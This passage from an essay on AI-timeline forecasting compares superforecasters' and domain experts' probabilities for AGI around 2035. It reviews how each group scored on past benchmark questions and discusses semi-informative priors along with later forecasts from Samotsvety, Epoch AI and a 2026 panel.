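Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the timelines with the institute, reports two questions that bear on 2035. One asked when a single AI system would pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, answer expert questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn *Montezuma's Revenge*. The superforecasters gave this a 5% chance of happening by 2035, and their median date was 2060.

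The other asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave 1% by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050, and a straight line between the two gives about 6% by 2035. The experts gave 3% and 45.5%, which works out to about 14% by 2035. Only about 30 superforecasters and 15 experts answered. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070.

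Several teams, taking what they called the long view, noted that people had been predicting human-level AI for about 75 years and that the optimists had repeatedly been wrong. Others thought deep learning would need a further breakthrough that more computing power couldn't supply. One team cited a calculation that put the probability of human-level AI at 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. It used "semi-informative priors", which estimate when a technology will arrive mainly from how long people have already tried to build it. This method suits forecasters who think recent progress is a poor guide to how much work remains, but recent progress is most of the evidence available.

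The institute has since scored some of the tournament's short-range questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four were about AI, and these are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
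| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were too pessimistic, the superforecasters much more so. But they had been too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply wary of new technology.

Better language models drove all four results, so it is safer to count them as something like one result, which would favour the experts by about 3 to 1. If the four were unrelated, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. At 3 to 1, someone who had trusted the two groups equally would now give the experts three times the weight, and would put the chance of Bostrom affirming AGI by 2035 at about 12% after combining the two groups' forecasts.

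Even that may be too large a shift. Across the whole tournament, the people who did best on short-range questions held much the same views about long-run risk as those who did worst. Epoch AI similarly found that forecasters who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted 2025's progress about as well as those who expected it sooner. A forecaster can predict test scores accurately and still think, as Erdil does, that they are weak evidence of whether AI can do whole jobs.

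*Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that another panel, of 43 superforecasters, gave AGI a 12% chance by 2043 and 40% by 2070. Those forecasts date from 2023, and they imply about 8% by the end of 2035, assuming a constant yearly chance of AGI arriving until it does. Some successful forecasters were less sceptical. In January 2023, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 31% chance that an AI able to pass a demanding Turing test would exist by 2030, about thirty times the tournament superforecasters' figure for Bostrom's verdict.

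Superforecasters' estimates have risen since then. Those on the institute's 2026 panel give AGI a 13% to 16% chance of arriving by 2035, even though the panel's definition is in most respects harder to meet than the tournament's list of tests. The two groups may not contain the same people, so the rise doesn't show how many individuals changed their minds.
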